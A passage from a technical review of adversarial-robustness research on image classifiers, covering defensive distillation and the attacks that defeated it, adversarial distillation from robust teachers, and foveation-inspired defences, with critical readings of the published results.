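Papernot and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with JSMA, the attack that changes a few pixels by large amounts. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network assign each one to each of the nine other classes, for 900 attempts per network. An attempt counted as a failure if it needed to change more than 112 input values, which is 14% of an MNIST image and just under 4% of a CIFAR-10 image. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

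| Temperature | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91.00% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67.00% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

At a temperature of 100, only 4 of the 900 attempts succeeded on MNIST and 46 on CIFAR-10. Distillation at a temperature of 1 gave almost no protection. The benefit levelled off around a temperature of 40, where the highest of the ten probabilities on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.11. The highest probability cannot be lower than 0.1, so a higher temperature could hardly soften the labels further.

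The defence had little effect on clean accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy fell by less than 1.28 percentage points from a baseline of 99.51% at every temperature. On CIFAR-10, it fell by at most 1.37 points from a baseline of 80.95%, and at T = 20 it rose to 81.39%.

Papernot and colleagues also measured how many input values JSMA had to change on average to reach a wrong class. The average rose from 1.55% of input values to 13.79% at T = 20 on MNIST, and from 0.39% to 2.56% at T = 50 on CIFAR-10. They attributed the improvement to smaller gradients. At T = 100, the average size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network.

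They read these tiny gradients as a sign of a smoother function, but the values are suspiciously small. A function this flat across the range of valid images could not change its predicted class there, yet JSMA still found some adversarial inputs. A value of 10⁻⁴⁰ is also too small for the 32-bit numbers in their programs to store at full precision.

Papernot and colleagues cautioned that other attacks, such as L-BFGS and FGSM, might still work. But they did not expect the defence to start an arms race, because they considered the existing attacks close to optimal against any model and saw no clear way for an attacker to exploit knowledge of the defence.

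### Why the attacks failed

Carlini and Wagner (2016) found a way to attack defensively distilled networks in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. During training, the softmax divides the logits by the temperature T, so the network learns logits about T times larger. These logits stay large when the temperature returns to 1. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an undistilled MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

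Logits of this size cause a numerical problem. If a two-class network gives logits of 1000 and 0, the probability of the second class is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient of the softmax to zero. An attack that relies on this gradient then has no direction in which to change the input, which is a case of gradient masking.

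An attacker can undo the effect by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. With T = 100, logits of 1000 and 0 become 10 and 0. The probability of the second class is then about 0.000045, and its rate of change with respect to its own divided logit is also about 0.000045. The division does not change the ranking of the classes, so any input that fools the network with divided logits also fools the original network.

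Papernot and colleagues had run JSMA on the softmax probabilities, where the gradients vanish. The attack's original version avoids this problem by using the logits, but Carlini and Wagner explained that it fails on distilled networks for another reason. It gives changes in all the logits equal weight, even those of classes whose probability is practically zero, and larger logits make this flaw worse. For example, it may reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 because the same pixel raises the logit of such a class by 15.

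Carlini and Wagner's modified attack uses the probabilities after the division and picks one pixel at a time instead of a pair. On MNIST at T = 100, it reached the target class for 96.4% of images and changed an average of 36.4 pixels. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. This comparison gives no sign that distillation makes networks harder to fool, but it doesn't show that distillation makes them easier to fool either, because the attack had been tuned to distilled networks.

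In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against FGSM. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of test images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100. This result does not refute the objection, because FGSM leaves a pixel unchanged where the gradient is zero, so vanishing gradients would also make the attack fail.

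Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, showed that a small change to FGSM is enough to get past the defence. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is

∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for the class that the loss treats as correct and 0 for the others. Ordinary FGSM raises the loss for the true class. A distilled network gives that class a probability of almost 1, so the gradient for its logit is 1 − 1 = 0. Targeted FGSM instead lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, whose probability is almost 0, and the gradient for that class's logit is 0 − 1 = −1. In tests on two MNIST classes at T = 30, targeted FGSM fooled the distilled network and ordinary FGSM did not. Ross and Doshi-Velez had already observed this difference but could not explain it.

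Carlini and Wagner noted that FGSM fails against distilled networks even after the attacker divides the logits by T, but they could not explain why. Katzir and Elovici's explanation does not apply because the gradients are no longer zero after this division.

Katzir and Elovici also argued more broadly from their formula that blocking targeted attacks would require a network that cannot learn, because these attacks use the same gradient that training needs. This does not follow, because a usable gradient gives an attack a direction but does not guarantee success. PGD-trained networks have usable gradients and remain trainable, yet many attacks on them fail to find a sufficiently harmful change within the budget.

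### The Carlini-Wagner attack

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which followed in August 2016, Carlini and Wagner developed an attack that does not depend on the softmax at all. To make the network predict a target class t, it searches for the perturbation δ that minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ z(x′)ᵢ − z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

The function f measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit. If the target's logit is 3 and the highest other is 7, f is 4. With the usual setting of κ = 0, f reaches zero when the two are equal, and from then on the search is only for a smaller perturbation. With a higher κ, the target's logit must exceed all the others by at least κ. If the target's logit is 0 and the highest other is 1000, f is 1000, and its slope is −1 for the target's logit and 1 for the other, so the gradient doesn't round to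 zero.

The search must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner did this with a change of variables,

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1),

and searched over w instead of δ. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every value of w gives a valid image. Standard optimizers can then run without having to clip the pixels after each step.

The constant c controls the trade-off between keeping the perturbation small and making the attack succeed. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and fails, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. The attacker uses binary search to find the smallest value that works, with up to 10,000 optimization steps for each value tried.

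Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f. Attacks using the cross-entropy loss, as earlier ones had, always succeeded on an ordinary MNIST network, but their average L2 distance was 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit-based function. The cross-entropy gradient was about 0.000001 near the original image and 0.5 near the adversarial one, so a value of c large enough to start the search was about a million times too large by the end. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so a single value of c works throughout the search.

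For the other two norms, the attack runs in rounds. The L0 version first allows changes to every pixel, finds an adversarial input, and then stops changing the pixel that contributes least. It repeats this until changing the remaining pixels no longer produces an adversarial input. The L-infinity version penalizes only changes above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all changes fall below it.

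All three versions succeeded on every image tested, with or without distillation. The table gives the average perturbation size for randomly chosen target classes, with distillation at T = 100.

| Norm | MNIST: undistilled | MNIST: distilled | CIFAR-10: undistilled | CIFAR-10: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

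Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This is fair for MNIST, where the L2 distance between the original images and their adversarial versions rose by 25%. On CIFAR-10 it rose by 82%, a larger effect than their wording suggests, but the resulting distance of 0.60 is still tiny. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, it changes each value by fewer than three of the 255 brightness steps. Some of the increase may also come from the attack working less well on distilled networks.

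They then varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. The success rate of JSMA fell rapidly, as in the original tests. But the average distance found by the new L2 attack had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05). If higher temperatures had made the networks more robust, this distance should have grown.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked a distilled MNIST network without using its gradients, by giving it adversarial inputs made against an undistilled network. Raising κ makes the undistilled network more confident in its wrong answer, and the inputs then transfer more often. Nearly all the inputs transferred between two undistilled networks at κ = 20. Transfer to the distilled network reached 100% at κ = 40, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it.

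### Soft labels or large logits

The attacks show that the protection was mostly illusory, but not whether the soft labels contributed to it. Papernot and colleagues had tested this by training an MNIST network on fixed soft labels, which gave the correct class a probability of 0.9 and each of the others the same small probability. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time. They inferred that the defence depends on information about which classes look alike. But the network with fixed labels seems to have been trained at the ordinary temperature, so temperature could equally explain why it did worse than the distilled network.

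Katzir and Elovici trained a single network on one-hot labels at a high temperature, then used it at a temperature of 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was about as accurate and as resistant to attack as a network trained with defensive distillation, so the first network and its soft labels were unnecessary.

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, distilled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network into a second network of the same type at a temperature of 30. The second network had an accuracy of 94.92% on clean images and 0.0% under a 20-step PGD attack. The first network had presumably trained at a temperature of 1, so the second could copy it without learning larger logits. If so, soft labels without large logits did not even give the appearance of robustness.

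Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) later reported the same effect as a new finding in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*. They trained networks at various temperatures and tested them at a temperature of 1, without soft labels or adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, raising the training temperature from 1 to 100 raised accuracy under a 20-step untargeted PGD attack from 0% to 94.29%. Clean accuracy was 95.05%, so the attack barely lowered it. Under a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy rose only from 19.19% to 37.32%.

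Xuan and colleagues described this as a surprising benefit of high temperatures. They argued that attacking at a temperature of 1 leaves the gradients at full strength, but it weakens them when the network has enlarged logits. Even the 37.32% is probably too high, because their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack was not strong. It failed to fool the ordinary network on 19.19% of the images, while PGD fooled that network on all of them.

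### The 2017 extension

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that the original defence masked gradients and that inputs made against other networks could get past it. They therefore kept the temperature at 1 throughout and changed the information passed to the second network to how uncertain the first network is about each training image.

They measured this uncertainty with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. The first network processes each image 20 times, with different units switched off each time, and the variance of its logits across these runs is the uncertainty σ(x). The second network has one additional class, for outliers. Its training labels are

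correct class: 1 − α · σ(x)/σ_max
outlier class: α · σ(x)/σ_max,

where σ_max is the highest uncertainty on any training image and α sets how much the uncertainty counts. With α = 0.9, an image with half the maximum uncertainty gets a label of 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. The most uncertain image gets 0.1 and 0.9, so the network learns to treat it as an outlier. The aim is for the network to give an adversarial input either its original class or the outlier class. An additional term in the loss, based on the gap between the logits of the correct class and its strongest rival, is meant to handle very small perturbations.

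On MNIST, a network with the extended defence had a clean accuracy of 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and rejected fewer than 1% of clean images as outliers. Without the defence, a gradient attack related to FGSM fooled the network 90.8% of the time, JSMA 92.2% and a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack 96.0%. With it, the network correctly classified or rejected a large share of the inputs from the first two attacks when the perturbation had an L2 norm below 4. Above a norm of about 5, the perturbations began to alter the digits themselves.

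The variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack could still evade the defence when κ was between 2 and 2.5. Adversarial inputs made against other networks, defended or not, succeeded about as often as direct attacks, which suggests that the extended defence relies less on gradient masking than original defensive distillation did. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary, and it covered only MNIST, which is unusually easy to defend.

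### Distillation from robust networks

Defensive distillation was meant to create robustness by copying an ordinary network. Current methods, known as adversarial distillation, transfer robustness from a teacher network that is already robust to a student network, which is usually smaller. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) describes adversarial training as the source of the robustness and distillation as an efficient way to transfer it.

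Goldblum and colleagues found that a student can gain some robustness from a robust teacher even when it is distilled only on clean images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 teacher had 44.46% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and its smaller student had 38.21%. The transfer was much weaker from a larger teacher trained with TRADES, which had 56.61% robust accuracy while its student had only 21.69%.

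They therefore combined distillation with the min-max objective in a method called adversarially robust distillation. For each training image, PGD finds a perturbation that raises the student's loss. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the student's probabilities on the perturbed image and the teacher's probabilities on the clean image. With the first teacher, the student's robust accuracy rose to 50.22%, which was higher than the teacher's robust accuracy.

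Later methods keep this structure and vary what the student copies. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, alter each image in two ways within the same perturbation budget. One copy is adversarial for the student, and the other must give the teacher a loss no higher than the clean image does. They report consistent gains over strong earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies the approach to networks whose robustness can be proved.

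The choice of teacher can matter more than the method. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) compares students of many published robust networks with a network trained by TRADES without a teacher, which had 46.46% accuracy under AutoAttack. Depending on the teacher, the students' accuracy ranged from more than 3 percentage points below this to more than 3 points above it.

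Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the bad results to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six methods and ten random starts, and looked for CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong under attack. Of the 50,000 training images, they found 5,217 for a small residual network and 1,559 for a much wider one. A large teacher may be confident about an image because of features that a small student cannot represent. The student can then match this confidence only by memorizing irrelevant details of the image, which makes the student easier to attack. They proved that this happens in a simplified two-layer network.

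They also compared two robust teachers across five distillation methods and measured each teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images by the entropy of its probabilities. For ten classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 2.30, when all classes are equally likely.

| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Student: clean | Student: AutoAttack | Robust accuracy lost late in training |
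|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| 1.882 | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

Two teachers differ in more than their entropy, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But across a larger collection of published networks, teachers with higher entropy on these images also tended to have more robust students, while teachers with higher robust accuracy tended to have less robust ones. Papernot and colleagues had argued that confident labels on ambiguous images harm a network. Lee and Chung's results support a version of that argument for students that also train on adversarial inputs. In this version, how ambiguous an input is depends on what the student can learn.

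## Choosing what the network looks at: foveation

People see fine detail only in a small area at the centre of their gaze, which falls on a part of the retina called the fovea. They move their eyes to see different parts of a scene in detail. An image classifier usually processes the whole photograph at the same resolution, and foveation makes this processing more selective.

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) proposed foveation as a defence in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. ImageNet contains objects at many positions and sizes, so networks trained on it learn to recognise an object after it has been shifted or enlarged. A perturbation looks nothing like an object, and training does not teach the network to respond to a shifted or enlarged perturbation as it did to the original. A new crop should therefore keep the evidence for the correct class and weaken the attack.

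### Where the network is linear

The argument builds on the linear explanation that a perturbation works because many tiny effects add up. Earlier tests of that explanation used MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the object sits in the middle of the image at a fixed size. Luo and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG.

Let f(x) be the score of the correct class before the softmax. If the network were linear everywhere, then

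f(x + δ) = f(x) + f(δ),

so the perturbation shown by itself would get a score equal to the change it causes when added to the image. Luo and colleagues measured both quantities and found them unrelated. Close to the original image, however, the score did change roughly in proportion to the size of the perturbation.

They also tried adding only part of each perturbation. The part inside a box around the object did almost as much damage as the whole perturbation, while accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with only the background part. If the classifier were linear everywhere, an attacker would have no reason to favour the object, because changes to any pixel with a large weight would count equally.

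Their first hypothesis, which would explain both results, is that networks respond linearly to small changes in regions that contain an object they recognise, and may respond non-linearly elsewhere. ReLUs may be the reason, because they are linear for positive inputs and a recognised object keeps many of them active.

To check the hypothesis on many images, they drew a straight line between the scores at x and x + 2δ and compared its midpoint with the actual score at x + δ. For example, if the score is 20 at x and 8 at x + 2δ, the line gives 14 at x + δ. The errors were orders of magnitude smaller than when they assumed that the network is linear everywhere. The test is fairly easy to pass, since any function that bends little over a short distance would do so, and it covers only one direction for each image.

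### Splitting the score in two

Let T be the operation that crops an image and enlarges the crop to the network's input size. Both steps are linear, so T(x + δ) = T(x) + T(δ). If the network is also linear near the image, with weights w, the score after the crop splits into two parts:

f(T(x + δ)) ≈ w · T(x) + w · T(δ).

The second hypothesis is that the crop leaves the clean image's contribution to the score about as large as before but shrinks the perturbation's contribution. Suppose a positive score means a correct answer, the clean image contributes 10 and the perturbation contributes −12. The total is −2, so the network is wrong. If the crop leaves the clean image's contribution at 10 and shrinks the perturbation's contribution to −5, the total is 5 and the network is right again.

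The formula uses the same weights before and after the crop, which the first hypothesis does not justify. A cropped image is far from the original when compared pixel by pixel, and a network that is linear near each image may have different weights near each. The second hypothesis does not need this assumption, because one can measure both parts directly. Luo and colleagues compared f(x) with f(T(x)) to see how much the crop changed the score of the clean image. They then compared the drop in score that the perturbation caused before and after the crop. The crop changed the perturbation's effect more than it changed the clean score, as they had predicted.

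### The ImageNet tests

For each of the 50,000 validation images, Luo and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that caused an error. They used two methods, a version of the L-BFGS search that keeps the sum of the changes small and FGSM with a search for the smallest step that causes an error. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

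They then applied two kinds of crop. The object crop follows a box that a person drew around the object. The saliency crops are three regions around the points that a separate model rates as most eye-catching, and the network's scores are averaged over all three. The table gives top-5 accuracy.

| Network | Attack | Clean | Attacked | Object crop | Saliency crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | L-BFGS | 78.41% | 0.48% | 78.04% | 70.76% |
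| GoogLeNet | L-BFGS | 87.36% | 1.04% | 83.13% | 78.75% |
| VGG | L-BFGS | 85.36% | 0.55% | 82.58% | 81.62% |
| AlexNet | FGSM | 78.41% | 0.00% | 72.10% | 66.56% |
| GoogLeNet | FGSM | 87.36% | 0.06% | 72.85% | 69.95% |
| VGG | FGSM | 85.36% | 0.07% | 68.56% | 73.04% |

Luo and colleagues concluded that accuracy after a crop is almost the same as without an attack. This is true of AlexNet under L-BFGS, but the comparison overstates how well the crops counter the attack, because cropping to the object also removes distracting background. On clean images, the object crop raised AlexNet's accuracy to 81.92% and VGG's to 91.22%. VGG's accuracy on cropped images was still almost 23 percentage points lower with FGSM perturbations than without them.

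In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues removed the background by cropping each image to its object, then computed a perturbation for the crop. The perturbation reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 81.92% to 1.75%. Accuracy recovered to 76.83% when they shifted the crop slightly, so that it cut off part of the object and took in some background, and to 75.14% when they pasted the perturbed object back into the full photograph. Removing the background therefore cannot be the main reason why crops help. The experiment also shows that a network that uses a crop is as easy to attack as any other if the attacker knows which crop it will use. Luo and colleagues replied that the defender can always switch to a different crop.

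### An attack that is easy to undo

The smallest perturbation that causes an error leaves the image just past the boundary between classes. In the example above, it would contribute about −10.1 instead of −12, so a crop that removed only 2% of its effect would restore the correct answer. The network can therefore be highly accurate on these images even if the crop hardly weakens the attack.

Two other measurements in the same paper are better evidence. In one, every image got a barely visible perturbation of the same size, about 5.3 of the 255 brightness steps. For L-BFGS, this was the average change per pixel. AlexNet's accuracy was 11.66% on the full images, 54.01% with the object crop and 49.85% with the saliency crops. Luo and colleagues report that foveation generally improves accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. However, 54.01% is still 28 points below AlexNet's accuracy on clean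 images with the same crop, so perturbations made for the full image kept much of their effect after cropping.

The other measurement is how much larger a perturbation had to be to cause an error after the crop. The paper's text gives a factor of about five for L-BFGS and between five and eight for FGSM, but its results table gives 8 to 26 for L-BFGS and 3 to 6 for FGSM. By either set of figures, the crops substantially weakened the perturbations, which supports the second hypothesis for perturbations made without the crop in mind.

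The experiments are less informative about foveation as a defence. A deployed classifier has no person to draw a box around the object. The saliency crops avoid this problem and did nearly as well, but they depend on a model to find the salient regions. Luo and colleagues observed that adversarial perturbations barely affected this model, and explained that the attacks were not designed to target it. An attacker who knew about the model could try to mislead it too.

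The attacker in these experiments also targeted only one view of the image. The defender had an advantage because it chose a crop after the attacker had fixed the perturbation. But only a limited number of crops contain most of an object, and they look similar, so an attacker can design a perturbation against all of them at once.

### Attacking every crop at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed how. They cited the results of Luo and colleagues among the evidence that adversarial inputs stop working after minor transformations, which suggested that real systems might be safe. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for a single input that fools the classifier on average over a whole range of transformations. The attacker picks a target class y_t and a distribution of transformations t, and searches for the image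 x′ that maximizes

E[ log P(y_t | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ],

where E is the average over the transformations, d measures the visible difference between two images, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At each step the attacker therefore draws some transformations at random, computes the gradient through each of them, and moves in the average direction.

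A small example shows why this works and what its drawback is. Suppose an image has three pixels and the classifier is linear. Each crop moves the pixels to different places, so the classifier gives them different weights. The weights are (2, −1, 1) with crop A and (−1, 2, 1) with crop B. The attacker wants to lower the score and may change each pixel by 0.1.

| Perturbation | Made for | Change in score, crop A | Change in score, crop B |
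|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | Crop A | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | The average of both | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The perturbation made for crop A fails under crop B and even helps the classifier there, which is consistent with the second hypothesis. The perturbation made for the average weights, (0.5, 0.5, 1), lowers the score under both crops. Under crop A, it is only half as effective as the perturbation made for that crop, so the attacker must make it twice as large for the same effect. Athalye and colleagues also found in practice that wider ranges of transformations generally require larger perturbations.

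They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class. The transformations combined rescaling, shifts, rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, changes in brightness, and noise. Across 1,000 random transformations of each perturbed image, the network classified the result as the attacker's target 96.4% of the time on average, and correctly 0.9% of the time. It classified transformed versions of the original images correctly 70.0% of the time. Some of the perturbations were noticeable, though people could still identify the objects.

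The method also works on solid objects if the transformations include rendering a textured shape from different angles. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial pattern on its surface and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The network labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in two. The attack was less reliable on a printed baseball, which the network labelled an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10.

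The second hypothesis still holds for ordinary perturbations, which lose much of their effect when they are moved or resized, but these results show that it does not hold for all perturbations. An attacker who wants a perturbation that tolerates shifts and rescaling can usually find one.

### Defences that crop and rescale

Later defences used random crops so that the attacker could not know which view the network would see. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) took 30 random 90-by-90-pixel crops from each 224-by-224 ImageNet image, enlarged them to full size and averaged the network's predictions. The network classified 40% to 60% of attacked images correctly, against an expected maximum of about 76%. The attacker in this test had the network's parameters but did not know about the crops, so the perturbations targeted the full image,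 as in Luo and colleagues' work.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reported in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that applying EOT directly gets past the cropping defence, but they gave no accuracy figure for cropping alone. Guo and colleagues had also proposed four other transformations, such as rebuilding the image from patches of clean photographs. Against the strongest of these defences, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had considered.

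Athalye and colleagues gave a clearer figure for a related defence by Xie and colleagues, which enlarges each image by a random amount and places it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. Xie and colleagues had found that accuracy was still 32.8% under an attack on a small, fixed set of these patterns, and they dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. EOT needs only a random sample of patterns at each step, and it reduced accuracy to 0.0% with a budget of 8/255. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten, so that a single lucky draw would not count as a success.

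None of these attacks targeted the saliency crops of Luo and colleagues. Those crops depend on the image, so an attack would have to follow them as they move or work across a wide range of positions. But random crops, which are harder to predict than crops around salient objects, did not stop the attack.

### Imitating the retina

A crop is a crude imitation of the eye, because it keeps one region at full detail and discards the rest, whereas the eye's resolution falls off gradually. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) tests two closer imitations. "Retinal fixations" sample the image densely around a chosen point and more sparsely further away, which magnifies the area near that point and compresses the rest. "Cortical fixations" take four crops of increasing size around the same point, shrink them all to the size of the smallest,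 and process each in its own branch of the network. Both methods average the class scores from five fixed points, the centre and the four corners.

The points are fixed and the resampling is differentiable, so an attacker can pass gradients through the whole system. Reddy and colleagues did this, mostly using PGD with five steps. For budgets up to 0.02, or about 5/255, the two mechanisms raised accuracy by between 0 and 30 percentage points over the better of two baselines. One baseline was an ordinary network that averaged its scores over several crops, so the gain is beyond what plain cropping provides. With larger perturbations, the mechanisms made little difference. On CIFAR-10, both did worse than an adversarially trained network, and their accuracy fell to about zero at a budget of 0.05.

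On clean ImageNet images, the retinal version reached 62.90% accuracy, compared with 59.46% for the ordinary network and 61.28% for the one with several crops. The cortical version reached 56.32%.

Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, used blur instead of resampling. Their method, R-Blur, leaves every pixel in place and processes the image in four steps:

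1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Make one copy in colour and one in grey.
3. Blur each copy by an amount that varies with the distance from the fixation point.
4. Mix the copies so that the result is colourful near the fixation point and greyer away from it.

The distance e of a pixel from the fixation point is the larger of its horizontal and vertical distances, divided by the width W of the visual field. A formula fitted to human vision turns e into an acuity D(e), and the blur at that pixel has a standard deviation of

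σ = 0.05 · W · (1 − D(e)).

In an image 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 1 means no blur, and 0.5 means a blur with a standard deviation of 5.6 pixels. The grey copy has its own acuity curve, because the cells that detect colour and those that detect only brightness are distributed differently across the retina.

During training, the fixation point is random. At inference, a model that predicts where people look picks five points, and the network combines its scores from all of them. Shah and Raj attacked the system with 25 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and is part of AutoAttack. The table gives their results on ImageNet. The third column covers attacks with several L-infinity budgets, up to about 2/255. The last column covers ordinary image damage, such as fog, motion blur and compression.

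| Network | Clean | Attacked | Ordinary damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
| Retinal fixations | 67.7% | 2.2% | 32.5% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% |

Shah and Raj report that R-Blur improved overall accuracy on perturbed images by 12 to 25 percentage points over an ordinary network. Adversarial training was still far more accurate under attack, with about the same clean accuracy. R-Blur did better on images with non-adversarial damage, where adversarial training barely improved on the ordinary network. Their 2.2% figure for retinal fixations is also a useful check on the earlier work because they were a different team and used a stronger attack, although they chose the fixation points differently.

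Foveation accounts for only part of R-Blur's robustness. When Shah and Raj removed one component at a time, the noise added during training mattered most, followed by the variable blur. Using several fixation points instead of one also helped considerably. Blurring the whole image evenly improved robustness only slightly and lowered clean accuracy.

The noise also makes it possible to certify a network's answers. If a network gives the same answer for a large majority of 100,000 noisy copies of an image, a statistical test can certify that answer, with at least 99.9% confidence, for all images within some distance of the original. When the test used the training noise level, a network trained on noise alone had slightly higher certified accuracy than R-Blur. With twice as much noise, R-Blur was ahead by more than 10 percentage points on ImageNet at an L2 distance of about 1. R-Blur trained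 without noise kept more than half of the certified accuracy, so the blur also contributes.

The test of R-Blur against attack favoured the defence because Shah and Raj computed the fixation points on the clean images and kept them fixed during and after the attack. In use, the system would have to choose its fixation points from the perturbed image, and an attacker might be able to draw them towards unhelpful places. The certified versions of R-Blur also used fixed points, so the guarantee does not cover attacks that move them.

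Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of fixation points matters. For each clean ImageNet image, they tried 49 fixation points and counted the image as correct if any of them gave the right answer. This raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over the usual five fixation points, so for at least that share of images, the network's answer depends on the fixation point.

### Systems that choose where to look

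In active vision systems, the network selects which part of an image to process next based on what it has processed so far. In *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024) tested two existing systems that were not designed as defences. GFNet first processes a shrunken version of the whole image and then a series of small crops, selecting their positions one at a time. FALcon starts from a grid of points, expands a box around each point that seems to lie on an object, and classifies the contents of the best box.

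All their attacks were black-box, using perturbations made against other networks with a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, with PGD inputs made against ResNet-34, a standard residual network, GFNet had 57.82% accuracy and FALcon 49.83%, compared with 31.46% for an ordinary ResNet-50. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 47.63%, which was close to its clean accuracy, so the perturbations hardly affected it.

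Much of GFNet's advantage may come from shrinking the image, which blurs the perturbation. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by shrinking the attacked images to GFNet's resolution of 96 by 96 pixels before giving them to the ordinary ResNet-50. They also made perturbations directly at that resolution, so that no shrinking followed.

| PGD inputs | Ordinary ResNet-50 at 96 × 96 | GFNet |
|---|---|---|
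| None (clean images) | 52.42% | 75.88% |
| Made at full size against ResNet-34 | 46.03% | 57.82% |
| Made at full size against ResNet-50 | 46.00% | 51.85% |
| Made at 96 × 96 against ResNet-34 | 13.24% | 34.40% |
| Made at 96 × 96 against ResNet-50 | 0.30% | 17.96% |

Shrinking the images greatly lowered the ordinary network's clean accuracy, because it had trained on larger ones. The full-size perturbations then lowered its accuracy by only about 6 more points, but they lowered GFNet's by 18 or more. When the attacker worked at the lower resolution, GFNet's accuracy fell to 34.40% or 17.96%, even though the attacker still knew nothing about GFNet's parameters or how it chooses its crops. Mukherjee and colleagues left white-box attacks to later work, so their results don't show how well GFNet or FALcon would do against an informed attacker.

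The most recent of these systems resembles the eye more closely. *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) samples the image along rings that are spaced more widely with distance from the fixation point. The system stores these samples in a map of the scene and learns where to look while it learns its task. Networks trained together with their own gaze strategy classified images better than networks trained on random fixation points, even when the latter used the learned strategy at test time. The learned gaze also resembled human gaze in some respects, such as not returning to places it had just visited.

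These findings concern accuracy and gaze and are not evidence for or against robustness, but they matter for testing such a system. If the network's recognition adapts to its own gaze strategy, an attack that disrupts the gaze could do more damage than one that does not. A test with fixed fixation points, like the one for R-Blur, would miss this effect.

### The multi-resolution dispute

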